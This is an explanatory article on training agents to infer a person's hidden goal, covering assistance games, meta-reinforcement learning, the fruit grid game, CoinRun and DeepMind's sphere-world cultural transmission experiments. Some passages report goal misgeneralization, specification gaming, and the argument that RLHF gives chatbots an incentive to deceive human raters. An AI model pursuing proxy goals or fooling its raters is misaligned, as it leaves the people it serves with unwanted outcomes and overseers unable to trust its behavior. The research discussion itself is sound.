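# Training agents to infer a person's goal from demonstrations and feedback

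## What it means to train an agent to find out the goal

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from what they do or say. For example, a guest who sees the host carry plates to the kitchen infers that the host wants to clear the table, and picks up the glasses. Machine-learning researchers have tried to give this ability to artificial agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions, and are now usually neural networks. They train the agent on a very large number of small tasks in which a partner knows the goal and the agent does not. A person then takes the partner's place, and the agent has to find out what this person wants without further training. The work combines meta-learning, which studies how systems can learn to learn, with AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

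In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) built a small game in which two players move around a five-by-five grid that holds ten pieces of fruit, lemons and plums. When either player enters a square with fruit, the fruit disappears, and both players gain a point if it was the right kind or lose one if it was the wrong kind. The right kind changes from game to game, and only one player knows it. The other player, the helper, sees the nearby part of the grid and its partner's movements there. A game lasts ten moves, so a helper that waits until it is certain leaves fruit uncollected. If the partner walks past a plum to reach a lemon, the helper already has good evidence. By the end of training, the helpers used such evidence, and they could still do so, less reliably, when a person controlled the partner.

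Woodward and colleagues call the player who knows the goal the *principal* and the helper the *assistant*. Here, a principal is the person whose goal the agent should serve, or a stand-in for that person. The term is also used well outside grid worlds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes a human principal with private preferences, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, describes how Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models ranks several principals, with the company first, then the businesses that deploy the model, then the end users. A *training partner* is whatever plays the principal's part during training. In the fruit game it was a second neural network that learned alongside the assistant, but it can also be a scripted bot or a recording of a human player.

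### Three ways to give an agent a goal

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions given what it observes. A *reward* is a number that the environment returns after an action, and an *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, such as one game of ten moves. Training changes the policy to increase the average total reward per episode. When the policy is a neural network, this means changing its weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs.

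The most direct way to give an agent a goal is to fix it in the weights. If a designer rewards a network for collecting lemons in every episode, it learns to collect lemons. The goal isn't part of the network's input, so switching to plums takes new training. Woodward and colleagues object that this approach requires people to define rewards or record demonstrations before training begins, when they know least about what information the agent will need.

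A designer can also state the goal in an instruction. The network then trains on both goals and receives a label, "lemons" or "plums", as part of its input. The principal in the fruit game gets its goal this way, and a chatbot's user gives it a goal similarly by typing a request. This works well when the instruction is complete, but often it isn't. A robot that unloads a dishwasher has to know which drawer the household uses for spoons, and few people would think to write that down, although they would readily point at the drawer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, made a related complaint that code-completion tools could not ask what the programmer meant when a task was ambiguous.

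The remaining option is to train the agent to infer the goal. The assistant in the fruit game receives no label identifying the right fruit, but its training reward depends on collecting that fruit. It can only score well by watching the principal, so its weights come to encode a procedure for working out which fruit to collect from what happens in the current episode.

### Slow learning in the weights, fast learning in memory

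This arrangement is a case of *meta-training*, or training across many tasks so that the finished agent can learn a new one by itself. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a robot chef. Every kitchen has its own layout, and much of what the robot needs is hidden in cupboards. Training from scratch in each new kitchen would be slow and possibly dangerous. A designer can instead train the robot in many practice kitchens, rewarding it for how well it performs after a short look around, so that it gets better at learning its way around new kitchens.

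Training involves two kinds of learning at different speeds. The slow one, or outer loop, is ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights over many tasks. The fast one, or inner loop, happens within a single task. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish methods whose inner loop also takes gradient steps, which are small corrections to the weights, from methods whose inner loop runs in the network's memory. Goal inference mostly uses memory. The network carries internal activations from one step to the next, and they change with what it observes. According to *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), the outer loop shapes the weights into a learning algorithm that can continue to learn after the weights are frozen.

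The fruit game shows the division. Woodward and colleagues reset the assistant's memory at the start of every episode and updated its weights only between episodes, so any information it had about the current fruit came from the last ten moves. In a simpler version with abstract shapes instead of fruit, they also replaced the memory with a network that reacts only to the current observation. That assistant moved on 80% of its turns but never collected an object, while assistants with memory earned 1.3 points per episode. The gap was less absolute when the principal lost points for each step and therefore left most of the work to the assistant. In that case, the scores were 1.3 points without memory and 3.2 with it.

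Researchers call this fast kind of learning *in-context*, because it relies on what the agent has in its input or memory and leaves the weights alone. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write such a policy as

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $o_t$ the current observation, $C_t$ the context gathered so far, and $\theta$ the weights, which stay fixed at test time. They add that merely conditioning on a prompt is not enough. The context has to carry evidence from which the agent can change its later decisions in a way that suits the task. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names the visible symptom: performance improves as the context fills up. An agent that obeys the label "plums" from its first move need not show any such improvement. An assistant that wanders at first and heads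 for plums once the principal has passed two lemons does.

Beck and colleagues note that meta-training needs far more data than ordinary training, and that it fits the learning procedure to the training tasks, which can make the procedure work less well on other kinds of tasks. They add that a meta-trained agent normally sees its rewards at test time and learns from them. The assistant in the fruit game does not see its rewards, so its success depends almost entirely on how well it infers the goal from its partner's behavior.

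### Why the goals and the layouts vary

Designers usually prepare an agent for unfamiliar places through *domain randomization*, which means drawing each training situation at random from a wide range so that the agent cannot rely on the details of any one of them. Training an agent to infer goals requires randomizing the goals as well. Suppose the assistant in the fruit game follows the rule "always take lemons". Lemons are right in about half of the episodes, so each lemon is about as likely to gain a point as to lose one, and the rule earns nothing on average.

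*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) describes a more elaborate case, a simulated 3D world built at DeepMind. Each task has new terrain, new obstacles and a new set of colored spheres, which the agent must visit in a particular cyclic order. The order is random and hidden from the agent, but an expert player who knows it may be present. With $n$ spheres, an agent that guesses picks a rewarded order with probability $2/(n-1)!$, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. It loses a point for every wrong sphere, so following the expert works much better than guessing. After training, with its weights fixed, the agent could follow a human it had just met and repeat the route after the human had left.

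The goal must vary between tasks, and the agent must also be unable to guess it from anything other than the principal. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, showed that a meta-trained network will ignore the evidence it is supposed to learn from if a single fixed solution fits all the training tasks. If plums happened to be the right fruit whenever the grid held more plums than lemons, the assistant could count fruit and never look at its partner. The tasks should therefore be *mutually exclusive*, meaning that no single fixed solution can solve them all. In a grid world, the designer can ensure this by choosing the right fruit with a coin flip, but real tasks are often harder to randomize. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests prescriptions and should adapt to each patient's history. Nobody can assign drugs to symptoms at random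 to force the system to read the history, so it may memorize the patients it trained on and do poorly with new ones. What people want in a kitchen or an office is similarly tied to their surroundings.

### CoinRun and the wrong goal

Training an agent on random layouts with a fixed goal can fail in a way that has influenced this field. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. A character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so it can make a practically endless number of them.

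Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Raw scores can mislead here because the agents sometimes touched the coin on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repetition of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, ran a more direct test by making the coin invisible, and the agent's score hardly changed.

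During training, "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves. Getting the coin was the *intended goal*, the one the designers had in mind. Going right was a *proxy goal*, a different goal that produces equally good behavior in training but can lead to different behavior elsewhere. *Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct. An agent that gets stuck against a wall has also failed, but this isn't goal misgeneralization because the agent isn't pursuing a goal. Nor is it goal misgeneralization if the designers rewarded the wrong thing, which Shah and colleagues call *specification gaming*. "Goal" here describes the agent's behavior and doesn't require the network to contain a representation of that goal.

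In CoinRun, agents did much better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. The levels were already very diverse in other ways, so the improvement evidently came from varying the coin's position. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare exceptions may fail to help. If each level is scored from 0 to 1 and a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels distinguish the two goals, a policy that always pursues the proxy falls at most $\alpha$ short of the best possible average score. If training stops once a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of that best score, it can therefore stop at the proxy policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. In two of their three test games, agents trained by domain randomization kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of levels distinguished the goals;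 in the third, 1% was enough. Researchers set up all these games to bring out the failure, so the results provide little evidence of how common it is in practice, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge of many of their own examples.

### Why goal inference looked like a remedy

The fruit game seems well protected when judged by Abdel Sadek and colleagues' measure. An assistant that always pursues lemons fails in about half of its training episodes, far more than the 10% required in their harder cases. The assistant can also get information about the goal at test time, whereas nobody could tell the CoinRun agent that the coin mattered. Shah and colleagues' possible remedies include more diverse training and agents that remain uncertain between the goals that fit their training, deferring to people where those goals conflict. Goal inference appears to offer some of both.

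Laidlaw and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, gives an assistant an incentive to deceive. The reward depends on what human raters approve of, so the assistant can raise it by fooling them. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer an *assistance game*, a two-player game in which the assistant and the human share a reward but only the human knows what it depends on. An assistant rewarded for what the human really wants gains nothing by deception and has a reason to find out more. Until recently, such games had fewer than twenty possible goals and involved tasks such as collecting lemons. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a building game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, and it helped real players. Their argument about incentives assumes that training can score the assistant against the true goal. This is possible in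 simulation, where the designers set the goal, but not with a real person, whose goal they don't know.

An agent trained on random goals can still learn a proxy. If the training partner always heads for the right fruit, then "collect what the principal wants" and "collect what the principal goes for" earn the same reward in every episode, however often the fruit changes. No training task separates the two, as was the case in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues found an agent that kept following a partner who led it the wrong way.

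An agent of this kind raises two questions. The first is which training partners, tasks and signals produce an agent that can infer the goal of a real person it has never met. The second is how to tell whether the trained agent serves that person's goal or only follows signals that correlated with the goal in training.

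## Writing down the training problem

The problem of helping someone whose goal is hidden has a standard mathematical form, which makes it possible to work out what training pushes an agent to learn. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) developed this form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because they found the existing approach, inverse reinforcement learning, too passive. That approach infers a reward function from a person's behavior, assuming that the person is simply doing the task well. But a person with a robot beside them may slow down, explain a step, or show it where the spare coffee is. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would also have the wrong goal, such as getting coffee for itself after watching someone get theirs in the morning.

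### The game and its score

Their definition, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, has these parts:

- a set of states $s$, such as the positions of the two players and the remaining fruit;
- one set of actions $a^P$ for the principal and another set $a^A$ for the assistant;
- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a^P, a^A)$, which gives the probability of each next state;
- a set of possible goals, one of which, $g$, holds for the whole episode and is visible only to the principal;
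- a prior, meaning the probability distribution that supplies the starting state and the goal;
- a reward $R(s, a^P, a^A; g)$, which both players receive;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

A policy for the principal, $\pi_P$, may depend on the goal. A policy for the assistant, $\pi_A$, may depend only on what the assistant has observed. Training tries to maximize their expected return,

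$$J(\pi_P, \pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^P_t, a^A_t; g)\right],$$

where the average runs over goals, starting states and every random choice along the way. In the fruit game, $g$ is "lemons" or "plums" and $T$ is ten moves. Laidlaw and colleagues set their building game in a version of the video game Minecraft. There $g$ is a complete plan of a house, block by block, and each correct placement or removal earns a point while each incorrect one costs a point.

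Because the players share the reward, the principal has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, paperclips or staples in any mix, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $g$, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1-g$. If $g = 0.52$ and only the person's own items counted, the best choice would be two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that learns from this only that paperclips are worth more than staples will make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, those two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot can infer that paperclips and staples are worth about the same. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

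This works only if the robot reads the signal as the person meant it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the optimal pair of policies as the best pair the person and robot could choose if they coordinated perfectly before the person saw the goal. But a person who meets a trained robot for the first time has had no chance to coordinate with it.

### Fixing the partner

A simpler approach is to choose a policy for the training partner, keep it fixed, and look for the assistant policy that does best with it. Laidlaw and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and others with showing that this turns the two-player game into a problem for a single agent. If the partner picks its action from $\pi_P(a^P \mid s, g)$, the probability of the next state given the assistant's action is

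$$P(s' \mid s, g, a^A) = \sum_{a^P} \pi_P(a^P \mid s, g)\, T(s' \mid s, a^P, a^A).$$

The partner's choices are now part of the environment's randomness, so the problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the standard model of one agent acting in a world whose state it can only partly observe. The hidden part of the state is $g$, along with the partner's memory if the partner has one.

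The sphere world isn't strictly an assistance game, because each player scores separately. But its expert bot follows a fixed script, so the agent again faces an environment with one hidden fact, the order of the spheres. The reduction fits the fruit game less well because the principal learned alongside the assistant, which kept changing the assistant's environment. Woodward and colleagues identify this as a source of instability in training. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* reduces the game to a one-sided problem in a different way, by pairing each assistant policy with the human policy that responds to it best. This gives the best achievable score, though real people may not respond as well.

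In a POMDP, an agent can summarize everything it has seen as a *belief*, a probability for each possible hidden state. For the assistant, this means a probability $b_t(g)$ for each goal. When the assistant sees the partner act, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

$$b_{t+1}(g) \propto b_t(g)\, \pi_P(a^P_t \mid s_t, g).$$

The assistant multiplies its belief in each goal by the probability of the partner's action under that goal, then rescales the results to sum to one. The transition rule drops out because it doesn't depend on the goal. As long as the assistant can't see its rewards, it therefore learns about the goal during an episode only through $\pi_P$, the training partner's policy.

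### The lemon and plum case

Suppose lemons and plums are equally likely to be the right fruit. The training partner steps toward the lemons with probability 0.8 if it wants lemons and 0.3 if it wants plums, and each step is independent of the last. After one step toward the lemons, the belief in lemons is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73.$$

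After a second such step, it is $0.64/(0.64+0.09) \approx 0.88$. If the rewards are +1 and −1 and the belief in lemons is $b$, the expected value of taking a lemon is $b - (1-b) = 2b - 1$.

| What the partner has done | Belief in lemons | Expected value of taking a lemon | Expected value of taking a plum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| One step toward the lemons | 0.73 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
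| Two steps toward the lemons | 0.88 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| One step toward, one step away | 0.43 | −0.14 | +0.14 |

With the same numbers, an assistant that picks a fruit before the partner has moved gains nothing on average. If it watches one step and then takes the likelier fruit, it gains 0.5 on average. Watching a second step raises this only to 0.55, partly because after a first step away from the lemons, plums remain likelier whatever the partner does next. The assistant can keep watching while it collects fruit, so it has little reason to wait for the second step.

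### How training produces the belief

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how a network can learn this calculation from the way tasks are sampled, without anyone programming it in. In 1,000 training episodes, half with each goal, about 320 of the lemon episodes and 45 of the plum episodes open with two steps toward the lemons. If the layouts match, the network's input is the same in all 365, so it can't respond differently to the two groups. Taking a lemon gains a point in 320 of them and loses one in 45, which averages 0.75, the same value that Bayes' rule gave. Training that raises the average reward therefore pushes the network toward the choices of a *Bayes-optimal* agent, which starts from the training prior, updates it correctly and acts to earn as much as possible on average.

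To behave this way, the network has to hold in memory whatever the belief depends on. In the lemon and plum case, the number of steps toward the lemons and the number of other steps are enough. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network to predict tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and found that its memory states formed a grid much like a table of heads and tails counts.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on 14 small tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten, the network predicted random observations, and in the other four it chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. After training, its behavior was almost indistinguishable from the optimal solution. The researchers also learned a mapping from the network's memory states to those of the Bayes-optimal agent, and the mapped states produced nearly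 the same outputs. Mapping in the other direction worked less well, probably because the networks kept extra information, such as the order of heads and tails.

These tasks had no partner whose behavior the agent had to interpret, and each episode lasted only 20 steps. According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), the result carries over only if some setting of the weights represents the Bayes-optimal solution and training finds it. Training can fail to find it, as the building game shows. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with memory using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and it completed essentially none of the house. A version without memory completed about 2%. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so the rewards most clearly favored leaving blocks alone, and the assistant learned to build almost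 nothing.

### When the person steps differently

Suppose a person now replaces the training partner. The person wants plums but walks toward the lemons first, perhaps to clear the far corner and leave the nearer plums to the assistant. After two steps, the assistant's belief that the person wants lemons is again 0.88. Its expected value for taking a lemon is +0.75, but the true value is −1.

Further evidence can make the error worse. Each step toward the lemons multiplies the odds on lemons by $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.67$, and any other step multiplies them by $0.2/0.7 \approx 0.29$. The odds therefore tend to rise if the person takes more than about 56% of their steps toward the lemons, whatever they want. The belief in lemons reaches 0.96 with seven such steps out of ten, and 0.998 with fourteen out of twenty.

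The update assumes that one of the training hypotheses is true, so it cannot detect when the person fits none of them well. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) calls Bayes-optimal agents ambiguity-neutral, meaning that they act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents behave differently when they lack knowledge, but it tests these changes on basic decision problems that are very different from a game with a human partner.

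A similar error seems to have occurred in the fruit game. Woodward and colleagues found that the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout the episode in 12% of episodes with people. Excluding those episodes, the assistants did as well with people as with their trained principals. This suggests that the inference was the weak part, although we can't tell from scores alone what the network had inferred. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a wrong model of the person did more damage. Assistants designed for someone who already knew the best option and made only occasional mistakes could leave a simulated person who was still learning worse off than with no help.

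People may also depart from the model because they are trying to teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mismatches. In the first, the person is teaching but the assistant takes their behavior at face value. In the second, the person is just doing the task but the assistant looks for deliberate hints. The paper proves that the first pair does better in any game with a shared payoff. This is a reason to have the assistant take behavior at face value when the designer can't tell whether the person will be teaching.

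### Choosing the prior

The designer sets the prior by deciding how often each goal appears in training. If lemons are the goal in 90% of episodes, the belief in lemons starts at 0.9. One step away from the lemons lowers it only to 0.72, and a second step lowers it below one half. A goal that never appears has a prior of zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero. So an assistant trained only on "all lemons" and "all plums" has had no reason to learn how a person who wants two of each behaves.

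The prior also determines how much an assistant can do before it has learned anything about the person's goal. Laidlaw and colleagues drew their goals from a collection of house designs and held some out for testing. Houses have regular structure, so the assistant can dig the foundation while knowing little about the particular house, and part of a roof is good evidence for the rest. The assistant needs specific information from the principal to add the final decorations.

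A prior can include different kinds of partners as well as different goals. Suppose half of the training partners who want plums step toward the lemons 70% of the time and the other half do so 30% of the time, while those who want lemons behave as before. If seven of a person's ten steps are toward the lemons, the agent's belief that the person wants lemons is now 0.59 instead of 0.96. The agent is also slower to help everyone else, since two steps toward the lemons now raise that belief to only 0.69. This example does not show whether any mixture of artificial partners comes close enough to real people.

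### Choosing what the agent observes

In the formal game, both players see the full state and each other's actions. The Minecraft assistant's input also includes both players' past actions. Woodward and colleagues never gave their assistant the principal's actions as data, so it had to infer them from what it could see. They expected this approach to transfer better to people in natural surroundings.

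Restricting the view can also teach the assistant to look for evidence. In one variant, each player saw only the squares next to it, and all the objects lay around the edge of the grid. The assistants learned to walk with the principal until it made a revealing move, then go off to collect objects on their own.

The choice that most affects inference is whether the agent sees its own reward at test time. Ortega and colleagues point out that the reward has to be included explicitly in the input if it can't be computed from the agent's observations and actions. In an assistance game it can't, because the reward depends on the hidden goal, so the designer has to decide whether to include it. The assistants in the fruit game and in Minecraft get no rewards in their input, while the agent in the sphere world gets its past rewards.

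If the assistant could see the reward in the fruit game, it would hardly need information from the principal. An assistant with a belief of 0.5 could take a single lemon, at an expected loss of zero, and learn the goal from the result. Hiding the reward removes this shortcut and matches the situation the assistant will face with a real person. The drawback is that an assistant with a mistaken belief can't discover the mistake from its losses and has to learn of it from the person.

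Access to rewards doesn't guarantee that the agent will use them. The sphere agent that Shah and colleagues paired with a misleading partner could see that it was losing points, but it kept following the partner. The expert bots in training knew the correct order, so the agent had little chance to learn what to do when faithfully following an expert lost points. Bayes' rule doesn't define a posterior for a history that has zero probability under the training distribution. A network's response to such a history depends on how the network happens to generalize, as Ortega and colleagues note about inputs and memory states that never occurred in training.

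### When training rewards watching the partner

Watching the partner added 0.5 points per fruit in the example because the partner's steps depended on its goal. If the partner had stepped toward the lemons half the time whichever goal it had, the agent's belief would have stayed at 0.5 and watching would have added nothing. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) similarly prove in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* that when different tasks lead users to send a chatbot the same signal, some error remains however much data or training the chatbot gets.

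Watching an informative partner helps an agent only if the agent lacks the information. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* gives a short argument that reinforcement learning cannot produce social learning in a fully observed, tabular setting where the expert's behavior has no effect on the agent's reward. "Tabular" means that the agent stores a separate value for every action in every state, with nothing shared between similar states. "Fully observed" means that the state includes everything that determines the reward, here including the correct order of the spheres. Those features fix the value of each action whether the expert goes left, goes right or stands still, so the agent gains nothing by conditioning on the expert.

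The sphere world breaks two of these assumptions. The correct order is hidden, so the expert's path gives the agent information it can't get elsewhere. The agent also uses a neural network, which treats similar situations alike, and tracking another player may be easier for it to learn than solving each layout separately. An assistance game breaks the remaining assumption, because the principal's actions change the reward. Even an assistant that knows the right fruit should watch the principal to avoid heading for the same piece. When Woodward and colleagues told the assistant the goal, the pair scored 4.9 points per episode, compared with 4.6 when it had to infer the goal, so in that small game the assistant got most of the benefit of being told the goal by inferring it.

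The agent's incentive to watch the expert can also disappear during training. In one run, the sphere world was small and flat and never became harder. The agent first learned to follow the expert and then to remember the route. With more training, it learned to find the correct order by trying spheres and watching its own reward. Its score kept rising, but no longer depended much on whether the expert was present. In a second run, the researchers enlarged the world as the agent improved, and the agent continued to rely on the expert.

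## Training an agent to learn from a demonstrator it meets in the world

The assistant in the fruit game only has to learn from its partner which fruit is right, and the partner stays for the whole episode. People often demonstrate a task once and then leave, so a new colleague who has watched somebody clear a paper jam has to remember several steps in the right order. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents to do something similar in DeepMind's sphere world. The article is the journal version of the 2022 preprint *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, which reports some additional experiments.

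They call this ability *cultural transmission*. An agent shows it if its score improves while it watches an expert and stays high after the expert leaves, within the same episode. The agent has to work out a hidden goal from another player's behavior and then act on it with its weights fixed. But each player collects its own reward, so the agent isn't serving the expert, and the expert isn't a principal in the full sense.

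### The sphere game

In the sphere world, GoalCycle3D, the positions of the spheres and their hidden cyclic order are new in every episode. The first sphere a player enters always earns +1. After that, entering the next sphere in the order earns +1, while entering a wrong one earns −1 and counts as the start of a new attempt. Going straight back into the same sphere earns nothing.

There are $(n-1)!$ ways to arrange $n$ spheres in a cycle. The game accepts the drawn order in either direction, so a random guess is right with probability $2/(n-1)!$. The researchers used at least four spheres because with three, every order would be correct. Partial solutions score much lower than complete ones. In one five-sphere game, a bot that kept circling through two spheres averaged 1.2 points, a bot that used four averaged 12.6, and a bot that completed the cycle averaged 23.5.

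The agent senses its surroundings with a 14 by 14 grid of rays. Each ray returns the type and distance of the object it hits, plus the color if the object is a sphere. The agent moves with five continuous controls, including turning and jumping. It perceives the expert only as an object that some of the rays hit. Because it never receives the expert's actions, it has to translate the movements it sees into movements of its own. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem.

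During training, the expert is a scripted bot that has access to the order. For ease of programming, the bot always walks through the center of each sphere, although touching the edge is enough to score. This leaves the agent some room to do better than its demonstrator.

### Why an agent may ignore a useful expert

Earlier experiments in grid worlds gave mixed results on whether reinforcement learning alone can teach an agent the value of such an expert. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Borsa and others (2017) trained agents to find and follow a scripted expert through a maze, rewarding them only for reaching the goal. Agents trained in a four-room maze could also follow an expert through nine rooms. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) point out in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that these agents did better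 than solitary learners only when the expert used information that the learners lacked.

Ndousse and colleagues built the grid game that GoalCycle3D extends. The game has three identical-looking goal tiles, and an agent loses 1.5 points for entering one out of order. The experts weren't told the order, but they were good at finding it by trial and error. The researchers used PPO, the same standard algorithm that at first failed in the Minecraft building game, to train new agents alongside these experts. Every new agent learned to enter one tile, take the guaranteed point and stop.

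Their explanation starts from the rule by which such algorithms change the weights. In its simplest form, the change is proportional to

$$\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the reward the agent collects after time $t$. Suppose an expert opens a door that the agent has never managed to open, and the agent earns nothing in that episode. Every $R_t$ is then zero, so the whole sum is zero, and the demonstration leaves no trace in the weights.

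Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict what the agent would observe next. The prediction is wrong whenever the expert does something unexpected, so the network has to represent the expert's behavior even in episodes without reward. With this addition, most of the five training runs produced agents that outscored the experts, though a few still failed completely. The successful agents waited while an expert tried the tiles and incurred the penalties, then followed once the expert had found the order.

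The size of the penalty mattered too. Agents trained without one found the order by themselves and didn't learn to rely on the experts, while those trained with one eventually relied on the experts too much. After about 500,000 training episodes, an agent that had always trained with experts stopped exploring when it was alone. When the researchers instead made three-quarters of the episodes solitary from that point on, the agent kept its ability to find the order alone and could still use an expert when one was present. According to Bhoopchand and colleagues, the agents from these earlier experiments lacked recall within an episode, so they could not continue along a route they had watched after losing sight of the demonstrator.

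### A measure of what the agent took over

A high score in GoalCycle3D doesn't show that the agent learned anything from the expert, since it might have found the order by trying spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore compare the agent's scores under three conditions, using the same task and the same fixed weights. Let $E$ be the expert's score, $A_{\text{full}}$ the agent's score when the expert stays for the whole episode, $A_{\text{half}}$ its score when the expert leaves halfway through, and $A_{\text{solo}}$ its score when the expert never appears. The cultural transmission metric is

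$$\mathrm{CT} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

With scores given as fractions of the expert's, some typical agents come out as follows.

| Agent | Full | Half | Solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the order alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Never scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows perfectly, remembers nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
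| Follows and remembers imperfectly | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The pure follower earns half the expert's score when the expert leaves halfway, which gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.5 = 0.75$. The table also shows that a value of zero can mean either complete independence or complete failure, so the metric needs to be read together with the raw score. A value of 0.75 can come from either a perfect follower or an agent that follows and remembers moderately well, a limitation noted in the preprint.

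The researchers computed the metric on training tasks and on held-out tasks. In the held-out tasks, a recording of a human player replaced the bot.

### What happened without each ingredient

The full method, MEDAL-ADR, is named for the initials of its five components: memory, an expert, dropout of that expert, an attention loss and automatic domain randomization. To find out which mattered, Bhoopchand and colleagues removed them in turn and trained each version from ten random starting points, or seeds. They tested the first four in a fairly simple world, 20 meters on each side, with five spheres and few obstacles.

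Without an expert, the agent scored zero. Random exploration hits wrong spheres far more often than right ones, and the agent learned to avoid spheres altogether. This version also lacked dropout and the attention loss, which only make sense with an expert, so it amounts to plain reinforcement learning with memory.

The agent's memory is a recurrent network with 512 units that carries information from one time step to the next. When the researchers replaced it with a network of the same size that had no recurrent connections, the agent again scored zero. Removing memory had a larger effect here than in the fruit game, where an assistant without memory could still earn some reward if its principal left it most of the work.

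The attention loss has the same purpose as the prediction objective in the grid game, but the network has to predict only where the expert is relative to the agent, using the contents of its memory and its current action. If $p_t$ is the expert's true relative position and $\hat p_t$ the prediction, training also reduces $\lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert_1$, the sum of the errors along the three axes. A special sensor supplies the true position during training, but the network never gets this as an input, so it doesn't need the sensor afterwards. Predicting the expert's present position worked better than predicting a past or future one. Without the loss, the agent treated the expert as background noise and scored zero. The loss rewards the network only for predicting the expert's position, so any reward for going the same way as the expert comes from the spheres.

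With *expert dropout*, the expert switches between visible and hidden with a small probability $p$ at each time step. Episodes last 1,800 steps, so at $p = 20/1800$ the expert switches about 20 times per episode, or once every 90 steps on average. An agent that only follows earns nothing while the expert is hidden, so remembering the order increases its reward. Agents that trained with the expert always visible learned faster at first, because they could score by following, but they ended with lower cultural transmission and could not continue alone. This version corresponds closely to the method of Ndousse and colleagues.

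Bhoopchand and colleagues call their list a minimal set of ingredients, and their experiments support this claim for one game and one learning algorithm. They suggest that the attention loss might be unnecessary in a simpler environment or with a stronger algorithm. They expect dropout to be needed more widely, because agents without it failed to develop recall even in a grid world.

### From following to independence

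The cultural transmission metric also shows how the skill developed in the run mentioned earlier, in which the world stayed small and flat and the agent eventually stopped needing the expert bot. The metric was low while the agent learned to move around. It rose to 0.75, the value for a pure follower, when the agent learned to follow the bot, and approached 1 when the agent could continue the cycle with the bot hidden. In the last of the four phases, the metric fell back toward 0 because the agent found the correct order by trying spheres and then completed the cycle more efficiently than the bot.

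The fourth phase is impressive as reinforcement learning. An agent with memory but no expert never learned to experiment this way, so following the expert evidently gave the agent enough reward to discover how the game works. But it is a step backwards as training in goal inference, because the agent has learned to use a score that a real person would usually not provide, and it has less reason to watch the other player.

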